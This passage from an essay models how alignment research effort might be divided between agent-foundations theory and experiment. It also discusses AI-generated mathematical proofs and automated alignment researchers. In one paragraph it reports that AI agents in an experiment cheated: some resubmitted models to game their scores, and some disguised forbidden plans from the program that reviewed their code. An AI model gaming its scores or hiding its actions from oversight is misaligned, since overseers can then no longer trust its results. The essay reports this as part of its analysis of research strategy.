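Someone who becomes almost sure that a simple theory exists should raise theory's share of effort from 9% to 15%, or to only 17% if completely certain. Raising the probability of the timing claim from 0.1 to 0.3 has a larger effect. The three probabilities are multiplied together, so the effect of each depends on how many times larger it could become. The probability that a theory exists starts at 0.5 and can only double, while the timing probability starts at 0.1 and could grow tenfold. Existence would matter more to someone who thought a theory was very unlikely to exist but easy to find if it did.

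The last row is close to Demski's position in his exchange with Shah. It shows that someone can favour theory without being at all confident in it.

Suppose a funder should spend 9% of its money on theory but spends 15%, because it puts the probability that a simple theory exists at 0.9 when 0.5 would be reasonable. In the model, this is equivalent to dividing the money correctly but having about 2% less of it. Spending 23% would be like losing between 6% and 7%, and spending only 1% would be like losing about 12%. If returns diminish in roughly this way, the long dispute about whether a simple theory exists has fairly small consequences for how people should divide their effort, as long as theory gets something.

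The model can include policy as a third option with its own chance of success, $P$, and divide effort in proportion to each option's chance. Someone as pessimistic as MIRI's leaders might put $T$ at 0.001, $E$ at 0.002 and $P$ at 0.02. Policy would then get 87% of the effort and theory 4%. If a successful halt raised the probability of the timing claim from 0.1 to 0.8 and the other values in the first row stayed the same, theory's share would rise from 9% to 44%. But experimenters would also benefit from more time. If their chance of success rose from 0.2 to 0.5, theory would get only 24%.

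### Where the model breaks down

Researchers often need both theory and experiment, although the model treats them as separate routes to success. Levine describes how experimenters trained a small network to add numbers as people do on a clock, where five hours after nine is two. They examined its weights and found that it represents the numbers by waves that repeat as the clock goes round. Nobody had designed this method, and it took an experiment to find it. Mathematics explains why the method gives correct answers, and a later theorem shows that a certain class of networks must develop structure of this kind.

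If success always needed both theory and experiment, the chance of success might be proportional to $x(1-x)$. The best division would then be half and half, whatever the probability that a simple theory exists. That probability would affect only whether the plan was worth trying. Real research probably lies between these extremes, so the 9% in the first row may be too low.

Another weakness is that the logarithm makes the first small effort very productive, whereas theory may need several insights in a fixed order, with little to show until the last one. Suppose it takes five, and each takes two years on average once the previous one is in place, with the same chance of arriving in any month. The chance of having all five within six years is about 18%. If each takes only one year on average, the chance is about 71%. But if extra people can't shorten the wait, because nobody can start on an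 insight until the previous one is in place, more money won't help. Keeping one team at work throughout would help, but short grants make that difficult.

The deadline is also uncertain, and a single best guess can be misleading. In MIRI's 2023 poll of its researchers, the median forecast for AGI was nine years away, the average was 14.6, and one forecast was 52. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the deadline is three years away, a 30% chance that it is six, and a 20% chance that it is twenty. If theorists need five insights that take two years each on average, their chance of finishing is about 2% with three years, 18% with six and 97% with twenty. Their overall chance is about 26%, and three quarters of that comes from the twenty-year case. They should therefore plan for a late deadline even if they expect an early one.

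This can exaggerate the case for theory now. If the deadline is twenty years away, many other people will have time to work on the problem later, so a year of work today makes less difference. Christiano used the same point to argue for research on AI that might arrive soon.

### Hundreds of new proofs

AI systems that do research could help insights come sooner. When MIRI announced that the agent foundations team was leaving, one commenter wanted the team's research to be ready for a time when AI could help people finish it. By October 2026, there was some evidence of what that help might look like.

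On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. Most results came from one fixed procedure that used, on average, as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each family answered one problem, the model made notable progress on about 9% of the problems. OpenAI decided which results were significant enough to publish, according to the International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

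Mathematicians have not yet checked most of the work independently. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others (Techno-Science, *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, 2026). About 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland thinks people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results (quoted in Engadget, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

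Even if many of the proofs turn out to be wrong, this is far more than any AI system could do when MIRI closed its agent foundations team. Some problems in the theory of agency are now clear enough for a system of this kind to attempt. One of Levine's problems is about programs that cooperate when they can prove that their opponent will too. Two copies of such a program that can each read only proofs of up to $k$ symbols will cooperate if $k$ is large enough, but nobody knows how large. The question has a definite answer, and a computer could check a proof of that answer. Other researchers have built an automated pipeline that writes proofs of cooperation in Lean for particular pairs of programs.

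### Proving a theorem and finding a definition

OpenAI's model worked on problems it was given. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which OpenAI published in August, also reports results on long-standing open problems, so mathematicians had already decided what to prove. In agent foundations, that decision is often the hardest part. Nobody has yet found a definition of a goal that would let people measure a trained system's goals, and there is no theorem to prove until someone proposes one.

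Logical induction is a good example. Once Garrabrant and his colleagues had the criterion that no trader can exploit the reasoner's prices, they could use it to prove many other properties of the reasoner. An AI system like OpenAI's might have found those proofs in days, but it isn't clear that it would have thought of treating the reasoner's beliefs as market prices.

A correct proof can also rest on a wrong definition. Levine imagines a tool that proves inequalities for mathematicians. Its proofs pass every formal check, but one of them establishes a weaker statement than its user had in mind. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but it can't determine whether a formula for "harmless" matches what people mean by the word. He says this problem arises at the start of building any AI system, since people have to define and measure what they want before they can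 train for it. A company that wants its recommendations to benefit users, but measures benefit by the time they spend on its site, may promote content that makes them angry.

Suppose researchers spend three quarters of their time on each insight finding the right definition and a quarter on proofs. If AI makes the proofs instant, five insights that would have taken ten years will take seven and a half. This modest gain may be an underestimate, because proofs also help people choose between definitions. A researcher could ask an AI system to work out the consequences of a new criterion overnight, and drop the criterion the next morning if it leads to a contradiction. Testing a candidate every day instead of every few months should lead to a good one sooner. People would still have to judge whether the consequences are the ones they wanted.

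Deconfusion aims to improve how people themselves think, so they need to understand the results. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) reports that a senior colleague of the writer tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. An unreadable proof would do little for deconfusion, though it could still support a useful guarantee about an AI system, as long as people understand the statement and a computer has checked the proof.

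### Automated alignment researchers

AI labour can also speed up experiments, and the evidence for this is more direct. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and could see one another's results. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor and received a score.

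The score measures how far a method moves the model from its original behaviour towards perfect behaviour. If a model is honest in 40% of test cases and training raises this to 70%, the method has closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues tested each kind of behaviour on three to five sets of questions and took the geometric mean of the scores, so a method that failed to improve the model on even one set got zero overall. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

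For each of the ten behaviours, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked in models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for a person.

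The contest was unequal, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' winning method was the best of about 150 attempts, so some of its lead may be luck. More surprisingly, the agents did no better when they started from a human idea. The 30 runs that began with one scored about the same as the 30 that began without one.

The agents still depended on people in other ways. Of their methods for reducing sycophancy, 98% were versions of one approach that was already prominent in the literature. In a single test without the literature survey, the agents closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%. When they worked with only one set of questions, their methods didn't generalise. People had supplied the tests, and so had already decided what would count as deception or sycophancy. The agents could then search for a method much faster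 than people can, as OpenAI's model could search for a proof.

Chen and colleagues also confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent only resubmitted the same model to try for a luckier score, but in others it disguised a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed its code. None of the cheating affected the reported methods, but Chen and colleagues warn that an agent that cared more about its score could do much worse. They cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automated research is most dangerous where people can't easily recognise a mistake. Mistakes are hard to recognise in the search for definitions, because no test can show that a definition of a goal is the right one. For its 2014 agenda, MIRI had deliberately chosen problems that people couldn't safely leave to an AI.

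Since the best division depends only on the ratio of $T$ to $E$, AI labour doesn't necessarily favour theory. If it triples both the probability of the timing claim and the chance that experiments succeed, theory's share stays at 9%. If it triples the chance for experiments but raises the timing claim's probability only from 0.1 to 0.15, the share falls to about 5%. The second case is more likely if AI systems are good at improving scores and poor at finding definitions. But agents that remove known faults may do little about failures that nobody has written a test for. If $E$ therefore rose only from 0.2 to 0.25 while the timing claim's probability tripled, theory would get 19%.

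The same labour could also bring the deadline forward. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on a test of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. AI systems that can help train their successors to behave better may also be able to help make them more powerful. If AI halves both the time each insight takes and the time until the deadline, the chance of finding all five doesn't change.

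These shares describe total effort, including work by machines, and people should divide their own time differently. If agents can search for training methods at $4 an hour, researchers will usually do more good by working on what agents do badly, such as choosing what to measure and how to define words like "goal". The share of human effort spent on such questions could therefore rise even while theory's share of all research falls.
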